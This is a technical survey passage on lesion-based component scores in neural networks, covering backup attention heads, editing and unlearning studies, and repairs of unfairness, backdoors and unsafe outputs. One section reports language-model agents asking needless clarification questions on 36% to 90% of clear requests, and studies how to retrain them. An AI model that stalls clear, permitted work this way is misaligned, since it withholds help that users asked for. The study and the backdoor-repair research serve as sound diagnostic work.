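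### Conditional co-ablation

A backup component's lesion effect grows when the components it backs up are turned off. *Conditional Co-Ablation* therefore scores each component by the size of its lesion effect with a known set P of primary components off, minus the size of that effect in the intact network.

If performance is the measure and P contains A and B, then C scores 60 in the six-component network because its lesion effect grows from 0 to 60. D, E and F score 0 because their effects don't change. The subtraction cancels D's large effect, which is unrelated to A and B.

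The actual method measures the change in the model's predictions for every possible next word, so it does not require knowing the right answer. If a lesion changes the logit of word w by d(w), and the intact model gives that word probability p(w), the size of the change is

Σ p(w) × [d(w) − m]², summed over all words, where m = Σ p(w) × d(w)

The result is then averaged over prompts. Subtracting m removes any shift that is the same for every word, because such a shift doesn't change the probabilities. The weights p(w) make likely words count more.

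A short proof shows why a second round of lesions can be necessary. Suppose the output contains the term

q + (1 − q) × b

where q is 1 if the primary component works and b is 1 if its backup works, and both are otherwise 0. A third component has the same activation as the backup but no effect on the output. While q is 1, the whole term is 1 whatever b is. Lesioning either the backup or the third component changes nothing, and the output's gradient with respect to each is zero. A score that uses only a component's own activation, gradient and lesion effect in the intact network must therefore treat the two alike. Once the primary component is off, the term equals b, and only the backup matters.

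The proof counts against single-lesion effects, but not against averaging over many lesions. In this example, the backup has Shapley and Banzhaf values of 1/2, while the irrelevant component scores 0 on both. Conditional co-ablation has the advantage of needing only two lesioned networks per candidate. The change in a candidate's lesion effect includes its interactions with every combination of components in P, so they don't have to be measured separately.

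The main test asked how well different scores find the eight known backups among the 141 heads that are not name-movers. AUC is the probability that a random backup ranks above a random other head, so guessing gives 0.5:

| Score | AUC |
|---|---|
| Single-lesion effect in the intact network | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact network | 0.665 |
| Lesion effect after removing the name-movers | 0.758 |
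| Correlation with the name-movers' activity in the intact network | 0.93 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |
| Same two lesion effects, divided instead of subtracted | 0.984 |

The fourth row shows that the intact network contains useful evidence about backups. The proof does not rule this out, because the correlation compares a head with the name-movers instead of using only the head's own measurements. Even at 0.941, only four of the top eight heads were on the list, because so few heads are backups.

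The labels also give conditional co-ablation an advantage, because Wang and colleagues chose the backups by their effects after removing the name-movers. A second test avoided this by using the intact network to choose five likely backups, based on their attention patterns, copying behavior and small direct contributions. On these five, conditional co-ablation reached an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single-lesion effects.

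The result depends heavily on the choice of P. When P consisted of three other heads, matched to the name-movers for damage and depth, the AUC averaged about 0.40 across sixteen such sets. P does not need to include all three name-movers, however, since the AUC was still 0.94 with only one of them in P.

A score can also find backups without removing the behavior. With the name-movers and the eight heads with the highest conditional scores removed, the model still got 78% of the answers right. Removing instead eight heads chosen by a gradient-based score in the intact network, none of them a listed backup, cut this to 18% but disturbed predictions on unrelated text more than three times as much. The study counts the first result as better because it is closer to the effect of removing the known backups. That criterion is sensible for mapping a circuit, but an engineer would have to decide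 how much disruption to unrelated predictions is acceptable.

Conditional co-ablation's advantage over simpler scores was also inconsistent in other models. In eight of them, the researchers removed four induction heads plus ten heads chosen by each score, and measured how much worse the models became at continuing repeated sequences. Removing the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than removing random heads in all eight models, but less than removing those chosen by single-lesion effects in three of them.

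### Where an edit works

An engineer can change the information stored in a model by editing its components' weights instead of switching components off. The value function is defined only for networks whose components are each on or off, and an edited component is in neither state. A score can therefore perfectly describe the effects of switching components off and still be a poor guide to editing them.

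Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this with 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights. They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of denoising. They added noise to the subject of a sentence such as "Paris is located in", restored the clean outputs of five neighboring MLP blocks, and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. They then used ROME, a method that edits one weight matrix, to try to make the model give a chosen false answer, and counted the edit as a success if that answer's probability rose.

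Edits did not reliably work better where the tracing effect was stronger, which suggests that tracing does not show where to edit. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was close to zero at most layers, and −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

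The 94.7% is probably due largely to one layer, the last. ROME's average success was above 96% at every other layer tested, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried four other editing goals, including erasing a fact, and three other editing methods. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. It explained the most when the edit had to produce the right answer from a noisy input, the task most similar to tracing.

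Their explanation is that an edit in one layer can override information from other layers: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They do not conclude that tracing misidentifies where the model carries the information.

A successful edit is also weak evidence that a behavior is located where the edit was made. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied an attempt to make a language model with 1,024 attention heads more truthful. The usual method selects the 16 heads whose activations best distinguish true answers from false ones, and adds a fixed vector to each head's output. This worked far better than editing 16 random heads in the same way, which seemed to confirm that the selected heads were special.

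Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best edit for each set of heads. Random sets of 16 often did as well as the selected ones, and both came close to an edit trained without restriction to particular heads. Of 24 heads tested one at a time, five were each enough on their own, though none was good at distinguishing true answers from false ones. The original comparison was misleading because it derived the edits from the same activations used to select the heads, which gave the random heads poor edits.

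Both studies mostly tested whether an edit can produce a new answer, and one effective place to intervene is enough for that. Removing knowledge might seem to depend more on where the knowledge is. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested this by planting facts about invented authors in known places:

1. Train a model on 90% of the questions about the authors.
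2. Pick a random 10% of its value vectors, which are the weights that carry each MLP neuron's output to the rest of the network. Train only these on the remaining questions.
3. Make the model forget those questions by retraining either the same vectors or a different random 10%.

Success meant forgetting the planted answers while keeping the others. The correct vectors did not do reliably better than the wrong ones in any of the 16 comparisons, which covered two models, four methods and two measures of success (every p-value was above 0.3). In one typical case, the overall score for forgetting and retention was 0.619 for the correct vectors and 0.625 for the wrong ones. Lee and colleagues also trained the vectors directly to reproduce the MLP outputs from before the planting, and the wrong vectors could do this about as well as the correct ones.

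The result applies to choosing where to retrain but does not extend to lesioning, because retraining one part of the network can offset knowledge planted in another, while switching off unrelated vectors usually cannot. The result also does not show whether the knowledge is gone or just no longer affects the answers.

### Whether the knowledge comes back

Like a dormant backup, suppressed knowledge does not affect the output until something else changes. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for such knowledge in weight vectors that encode particular concepts in two language models. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their use. Directly lesioning the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made the model less vulnerable to adversarial prompts.

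In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) make the strongest case for choosing the location carefully. They changed which sport three language models associated with each of 16 or 64 athletes. They aimed to edit the MLP layers that look up the sport, not the later components that turn it into an answer. To find the lookup layers, they trained simple classifiers to predict the sport from the model's activations after each layer, and chose the layers where accuracy rose quickly. They compared this method with choosing components by their effect on the output, as causal tracing does, and kept the number of trainable weights the same.

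They then tested whether the edits held up under a new question format and under retraining. When multiple-choice questions replaced the original sentences, the lookup edits produced the new answer over 40% more often than edits at other locations. The researchers also retrained each model on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested it on the other half. Models with lookup edits recovered about 20% of the forgotten information, while those with edits guided by causal tracing recovered as much as 63%.

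Guo and colleagues' results are consistent with those of Hase and colleagues on causal tracing, since choosing components by their effect on the output was often no better than editing the whole model. They dispute the broader conclusion that localization does not help editing, and this disagreement depends on both a different way of finding the location and a stricter test of success. Their evidence from retraining comes only from the athletes task, because in the other tasks the original answers returned too easily or hardly at all, whichever location was edited.

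The classifier results also cannot prove that the models store the sports only in the chosen layers. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by planting personal data about 1,200 invented people in models with one and seven billion weights. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group a separate random 5% of the eligible weights. Text about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all the weights. They then tried to make the models forget people from three groups and remember people from the other three.

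They compared three existing methods with an oracle, which they allowed to change only the weights assigned to the three groups to be forgotten. They used AUC to measure how well each method's changes picked out those weights. SimNPO, which trains a model away from unwanted answers, removed email addresses from the smaller model nearly as well as the oracle did. Yet its AUC was 0.515, barely better than chance, and the two methods that first try to locate the knowledge were no more precise. The oracle's AUC was 0.915, as expected, because it was given the location.

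Boglioni and colleagues then retrained the models on personal data from outside the test and prompted them 200 times about each of 100 forgotten people. The models revealed many email addresses after the two methods that try to locate the knowledge, fewer after SimNPO, and the fewest after the oracle. But SimNPO and the oracle were equally resistant for phone and driver's license numbers, and the larger model revealed no phone numbers after one of the other methods.

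These results agree with those of Lee and colleagues that a method can make a model forget well, judged by its immediate answers, while changing the wrong weights. The two studies seem to conflict because Boglioni and colleagues also count whether the knowledge returns after further training, which Lee and colleagues did not test. Stopping the immediate answers may be enough for someone who offers the model only through a controlled service, but someone who releases the weights needs the knowledge to stay removed, because users can retrain the model.

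The oracle's advantage may not come entirely from its location, though, since its training objective also differed from SimNPO's. A cleaner experiment would combine the two designs by using one objective to retrain either the planted weights or an equal number of others, then trying to bring the knowledge back. It would still be unclear how well the result applies to ordinary models, where Boglioni and colleagues caution that memories may not have a compact location.

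The damage to other knowledge also depends on the model. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varied the model while keeping the data and unlearning methods fixed. With all three methods, models that represented unwanted and wanted knowledge more separately lost the unwanted knowledge with less damage to the wanted knowledge. If the two kinds of knowledge share most of their components, no set of components can be lesioned to remove one and spare the other, even if the ranking is perfect.

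## Which components to change when repairing a fault

A fault is something a network does wrong, such as misclassifying the faces of one group of people more often than others. Engineers can repair it by lesioning harmful components, or by locating components connected with the fault and changing their weights. A single-lesion effect directly measures the result of a repair by lesion, because the measurement and the repair are the same operation, but no lesion score measures the effect of a weight change.

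### When a negative score means that removal helps

In the six-component network, all four of F's scores are −10, and removing F raises the result from 90 to 100.

The scores can disagree about whether other components are harmful. A negative single-lesion effect means the network did better without the component, so removing it is a repair if the gain also appears on new test examples. A negative Shapley or Banzhaf value means only that the component hurts on average over many combinations of components, most of which the engineer will never use.

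Suppose two components, H and I, together make a network overshoot the right answer, and a third, G, corrects the overshoot. G raises the network's score by 12 points when H and I are both on. If either is off, there is nothing to correct, and G lowers the score by 12 points. G has a single-lesion effect of 12, a leave-one-in effect of −12, a Shapley value of −4 and a Banzhaf value of −6. An engineer who removed every component with a negative Shapley or Banzhaf value would remove G and lose 12 points.

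Single-lesion effects can mislead an engineer who removes several components at once. Suppose components J and K do the same job and overshoot when both are on. The network scores 50 points with one of them, 40 with both and 0 with neither. Removing either one raises the score by 10 points, so each has a single-lesion effect of −10, but removing both lowers the score by 40. The engineer has to remove one and measure again before removing the other, as in greedy pruning.

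The scores disagreed in this way in the Space Invaders network. Fakhar and Hilgetag found that lesioning neuron 4 or −5 alone improved the game score, while neuron −4 was harmful according to the Shapley values. Both results can be right, although Fakhar and Hilgetag call them a contradiction. The harm from neuron −4 comes through its connection to neuron 0, and cutting that connection alone made no particular difference. An engineer who wanted to improve the network's play with a single lesion should have tried neuron 4 or −5.

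### Lesioning filters by Shapley value

Ghorbani and Zou first checked that their Shapley values identify filters that matter for accuracy. In Inception-v3, a large image network, removing the 10 filters with the highest values cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters did not change the accuracy.

They then used negative Shapley values to repair a network that classifies faces as male or female and was much less accurate for black women than for other groups. Their performance measure was accuracy on a set of photographs with equal numbers of black women, black men, white women and white men. Lesioning the filters with the most negative values raised accuracy for black women from 54.7% to 81.9%, and for the whole set from 84.9% to 91.7%. Accuracy on the network's original test data fell slightly.

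G shows that such a repair could have failed. It may have worked partly because of how Ghorbani and Zou estimate the Shapley values. They remove filters in random orders, stop each run once performance falls below a threshold, and count all later contributions as zero. Stopping early saves close to nine tenths of the computation, which suggests that the network usually fails after losing about a tenth of its filters. The scores would then come mostly from networks with few filters removed, which are much more like the repaired network than the typical network in a full Shapley average is.

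The same method made Inception-v3 resist an attack that makes tiny changes to an image so that the network misclassifies it as a class the attacker chose. Ghorbani and Zou scored each filter by its contribution to the attack's success rate minus its contribution to accuracy on clean images. Removing the top 16 filters cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1% and accuracy on clean images from 74% to 67%. But an attacker who knows which filters are missing can design a new attack that works. The success rate of attacks designed on other networks fell by 37% on average.

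Ghorbani and Zou compared both Shapley repairs with repairs that chose filters by neuron conductance, a gradient-based score. With conductance, accuracy on the balanced photographs reached only 88.7% after 105 filters were removed, many more than the Shapley repair needed. Against the attack, the conductance repair required removing 20 filters and left accuracy on clean images at 53.2%. Ghorbani and Zou don't report trying either repair with random filters or with the filters whose single-lesion effects were most negative. They did test single-lesion effects on a different task, making the network fail on one class of images, and found that removing up to 40 filters by Shapley value was generally more effective. That result does not settle which score is better for finding harmful filters.

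### Lesioning filters by comparing two sets of examples

Shah and colleagues repair networks with COAR, which scores every component separately for each input by fitting a forecast to random lesions. The engineer supplies a few target examples, where the network should change, and a few reference examples, where it should not. For each component they calculate a t-statistic:

τ = (mean score on targets − mean score on references) / √(variance on targets / number of targets + variance on references / number of references)

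They lesion the components with the most negative τ to improve performance on the targets, and those with the most positive τ to reduce it.

A component can have a negative τ and still help the targets. For example, a filter that adds 1 to the margin on the targets and 5 on the references has a negative τ, but lesioning it would lower both margins. An engineer can avoid selecting such a filter by also requiring a negative average score on the targets.

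The edits worked on several kinds of fault. In the first two rows of this table, the worst group is the subpopulation on which the network was least accurate:

| Aim | Filters lesioned | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the worst group of bird photographs (Waterbirds) | 210 of 22,720 | 64% | 83% |
| Improve the worst group of celebrity faces (CelebA) | 26 of 22,720 | 47% | 85% |
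| Ignore a blue square planted in the training images (CIFAR-10) | 25 of 2,306 | 37% | 84% |
| Stop recognizing chain-link fences (ImageNet) | 8 of 22,720 | 66% | 20% |

The edits to the first two networks needed only 20 training examples from each group. Average accuracy did not fall on Waterbirds, but test accuracy fell by 5% on CelebA. The blue square is a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a wrong answer. Ten pairs of images, with and without the square, were enough to find the filters that responded to it. Shah and colleagues could also correct any single mistake on the ImageNet validation images, with a median drop in overall accuracy of at most 0.2%. In one case, lesioning three filters changed the answer from "keyboard" to "ballpoint pen".

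The main experiments don't test edits to random filters or to filters chosen by another score. Removing eight random filters from so large a network would probably do nothing, so random filters would be a weak control on the fence task. Single-lesion effects would be a more useful comparison. The fence edit removed eight filters, but the COAR scores for that network came from lesioning 5% of its filters (1,136) at a time. Scores from much lighter lesions could do better, based on the earlier argument about lesion rates.

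Shah and colleagues say lesioning is probably not the most effective way to edit a model. They chose it to test whether the scores were useful.

### A second lesion that reverses the first

A component can be valuable in a healthy network and harmful once another component has failed. For example, according to *Effect of Eye Patching in Rehabilitation of Hemispatial Neglect*, Sprague reported in 1966 that a large lesion at the back of the cortex on one side left cats unable to respond to things on the opposite side. Removing the superior colliculus (a midbrain structure that helps direct the eyes) on the undamaged side partly restored the response, as did cutting the fibers that join the two colliculi.

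Later experiments used temporary cooling. In *Cancellation of visuoparietal lesion-induced spatial neglect*, Payne, Lomber and colleagues (2003) used it to cancel the effect of a cortical lesion. *Causal functional contributions and interactions in the attention network of the brain*, a Shapley analysis of cooling and lesion experiments in cats, describes the same reversal after a second deactivation in the opposite hemisphere.

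For example, a network with two components, L and R, scores 100 points if both are on or both are off, and 40 if only one is on, because the two sides are then out of balance. Removing R from the intact network loses 60 points, so R's single-lesion effect suggests protecting it. R's Shapley and Banzhaf values are both 0. But if L has failed, removing R raises performance from 40 to 100.

R's leave-one-in effect is −60, which has the right sign, but only because L is the only other component. In a larger network, leave-one-in would switch off all the other components too, and R's effect could then be quite different from its effect when only L is missing.

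Measuring lesion effects in the damaged network reveals such a repair, since R's lesion effect is −60 with L off. An engineer who receives a faulty network does this automatically, because that is the network they lesion. Reusing old scores is risky, for example when someone prunes a model and then uses the unpruned model's scores to fix a new problem. Conditional co-ablation would detect R by a large fall in its lesion effect, whereas it identifies a backup by a rise.

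The cat experiments also show how a lesion can lead researchers to blame the wrong part. *Seeing without a Scene* explains that removing the whole colliculus restores the response because it cuts inhibitory fibers that pass through on their way to the other colliculus. Silencing the colliculus's neurons with a chemical that spares those fibers does not restore the response. Similarly, zeroing the wrong slice of a transformer layer removes part of every head's output.

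### Locating neurons and changing their weights

Lesioning a component removes everything it does. Adjusting its weights can in principle correct the fault and keep the component's other functions, but the engineer has to search for the right adjustment. The engineer can use a lesion score, or an approximation to one, to decide where to search.

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, call their method CARE. It works in three steps:

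1. Fix one neuron's output at a chosen value, run the network on many inputs, and average a measure of the fault. Repeat for every hidden neuron under consideration.
2. Select the 10% of neurons with the largest effects.
3. Search for new weights for these neurons that make (1 − α) × fault + α × (1 − accuracy) as small as possible, where α sets the importance of accuracy.

The first step intervenes on one neuron at a time while the others keep working, so it is close to a single-lesion score. The search uses particle swarm optimization, which moves many candidate sets of weights toward the best ones found so far.

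CARE was tested on three kinds of fault: unfair predictions about income, credit and bank customers; backdoors in image networks; and unsafe advice from networks designed to prevent aircraft collisions. Crucially, the researchers repeated the search with neurons chosen by gradient, with random neurons, and with all the weights. This table averages their results for each kind of fault:

| Weights adjusted | Unfairness removed | Accuracy lost in fairness repairs (points) | Backdoor success removed | Safety violations removed |
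|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons chosen by CARE | 62% | 1.5 | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| Neurons chosen by gradient | 74% | 17.8 | 27% | 36% |
| Random neurons | 74% | 11.8 | 6% | 24% |
| All weights | 68% | 20.1 | 36% | 74% |

For backdoors and safety, the choice of neurons clearly mattered. For fairness, changing random neurons reduced unfairness more than changing CARE's neurons in four of the six tests, but it also lowered accuracy much more. Damaging a network can easily reduce unfairness, since a classifier that gives everyone the same answer treats all groups equally. A fairness repair therefore needs both a random control and a check on accuracy.

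The last row is weaker evidence that locating neurons first helps. The search over all weights had the same time limit as CARE's search over a tenth of the neurons, and it had not converged by then. The comparison also didn't include Shapley or Banzhaf values.

*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen et al., 2026) introduces SHARPEN, a repair method that scores neurons with Deep SHAP. Deep SHAP approximates Shapley values by propagating contributions backward through the network once, relative to reference activations, rather than calculating them exactly or estimating them from lesions. SHARPEN calculates each neuron's contribution in a faulty model and in a clean one, then ranks neurons by the absolute difference.

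Taking the absolute value discards the sign, so a high rank shows that the neuron's role has changed but not whether removing it would help. The need for a clean model also limits practical use. In the backdoor example, that model is the network from before the attack, and an engineer who still had it could simply use it again.

SHARPEN then searches for new weights, penalizing the fault, lost accuracy, changes in activations and large adjustments. In a test of the ranking, adjusting the top neurons reduced a backdoor's success by 99%, an adversarial attack's by 95% and one network's racial unfairness by 91%. Adjusting the same number of random neurons reduced them by about 0.5%, 0.5% and 36%. Adjusting the lowest-ranked neurons worked about as badly as adjusting random ones on the two attacks, and worse on fairness. A second search method also repaired the fairness faults using the same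 neurons, so the result does not depend on one search method.

These controls show that the ranking helps, but not that Shapley values are the reason. SHARPEN first selects suspicious layers and then neurons within them. If the random neurons came from the whole network, choosing the right layers may account for much of the difference. Comparing against random neurons from the selected layers would test this.

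SHARPEN also did better overall than CARE, but the two differ in both the score and the search. The results also depend heavily on the test. CARE almost eliminated backdoors in its own experiments, but in SHARPEN's experiments it cut their success rate by less than 2% on a larger image network. *Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair* (Vares and Johnson, 2025) names the lack of standard benchmarks as an obstacle to this kind of repair.

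### An agent that asks too many questions

*Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) tested whether locating a fault in a language model shows where to retrain it. The models acted as agents managing a small workspace, and they often asked for clarification when a request was already clear. For example, a model told to ship the draft addressed to Sam would ask which draft the user meant, even though only one draft was addressed to Sam. Four of the five models did this on 84% to 90% of clear requests, and Phi-4 did so on 36%.

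They located the decision by patching instead of lesioning. At each layer, they trained a simple classifier to predict from the activations whether the model would ask or act, then shifted the activations along the classifier's direction. At the best layer, this turned 72% to 100% of the unnecessary questions into actions, depending on the model. Random directions changed at most one of 74 decisions at any layer, but that test used a milder shift. With the milder shift, the classifier's direction changed only 12% to 20% of decisions in four models and 75% in Phi-4.

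Next they trained two versions of each model on the same corrections, using LoRA. One version could change only the layers around the located decision, and the other could change all layers. To pass, a version had to at least halve both the number of corrections an automated overseer had to make and the overseer's total workload. It also had to keep nearly all the legitimate questions and lose little general ability. Most models went through the whole procedure three times with new data:

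| Model | Passes when training only the located layers | Passes when training all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| gemma-2-2b | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Localized training was clearly better in one model and worse in the other four. Zavattari and colleagues tried to predict the outcome from measurements that take little compute, writing down each rule before testing it on new models. One rule used the angle between the decision direction and a direction for the style of the reply. It predicted that localized training would work in OLMo-3 and that training all layers would fail, but the opposite happened. A revised rule based on the depth of the located layer failed on Phi-4. They then stopped, as they had planned, instead of fitting a third rule to the same five models.

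In Gemma, the located layers were a good place to shift activations but not to train. Shifting the activations while the model ran cut the overseer's workload by 63%. Training only those layers made the model stop asking questions altogether, even when the request was ambiguous.

The number of layers trained may explain this failure better than their position. With three layers trained, gemma could not learn the corrections. With 8 to 12, it learned never to ask. When training covered 18 of its 26 layers, it learned to ask only when necessary. The study did not train a random band of layers of the same width, so it cannot separate the effect of location from that of training fewer weights. It used random directions as a control for locating the decision, but not for the training.

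Some faults occur without any faulty component, for example because the prompt lacks information the model needs. One study began with agents that asked a question, received the answer and then asked again, in 45% to 67% of episodes. The prompt had left out the agent's own earlier question, so the agent could not tell that it had already asked. Once the question was added, the repetition stopped completely in the two models retested.

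### What a lesion score implies about a weight change

Suppose an engineer multiplies a component's output by a, so that a = 1 is normal and a = 0 is a zero lesion, and performance is

g(a) = 100 − 160 × (a − ½)²

Performance is 60 whether the component is intact (a = 1) or removed (a = 0), so the single-lesion effect is 0. But halving the component's outgoing weights raises performance to 100. The component is too strong, which can't be seen by comparing performance with and without it. A component with a score of zero may therefore still be the right place for a repair, and so may one with a positive score.

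If a component's single-lesion effect is negative, meaning that zeroing the component helps, then at least one change to its weights helps just as much, because setting its outgoing weights to zero has the same effect as the lesion. The best weight change may help more. This guarantee does not extend to resample lesions, because fixed weights generally cannot reproduce activations taken from another input. It also does not extend to negative Shapley or Banzhaf values, as G shows.

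Even with this guarantee, the component may not be the best place to edit. An engineer could leave F unchanged and train a later component to cancel its harm, which would also bring the six-component network to 100 points. This is one reason why researchers dispute whether a successful edit shows where a behavior is located. Training may also fail to find the weight change that the lesion proves exists, or may find one that does more damage elsewhere.

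An engineer who plans to change weights can still use lesion scores to choose a few places to try, then compare the effects with those of changing weights at random places in the same layers, similar to the comparison with random sets in pruning.
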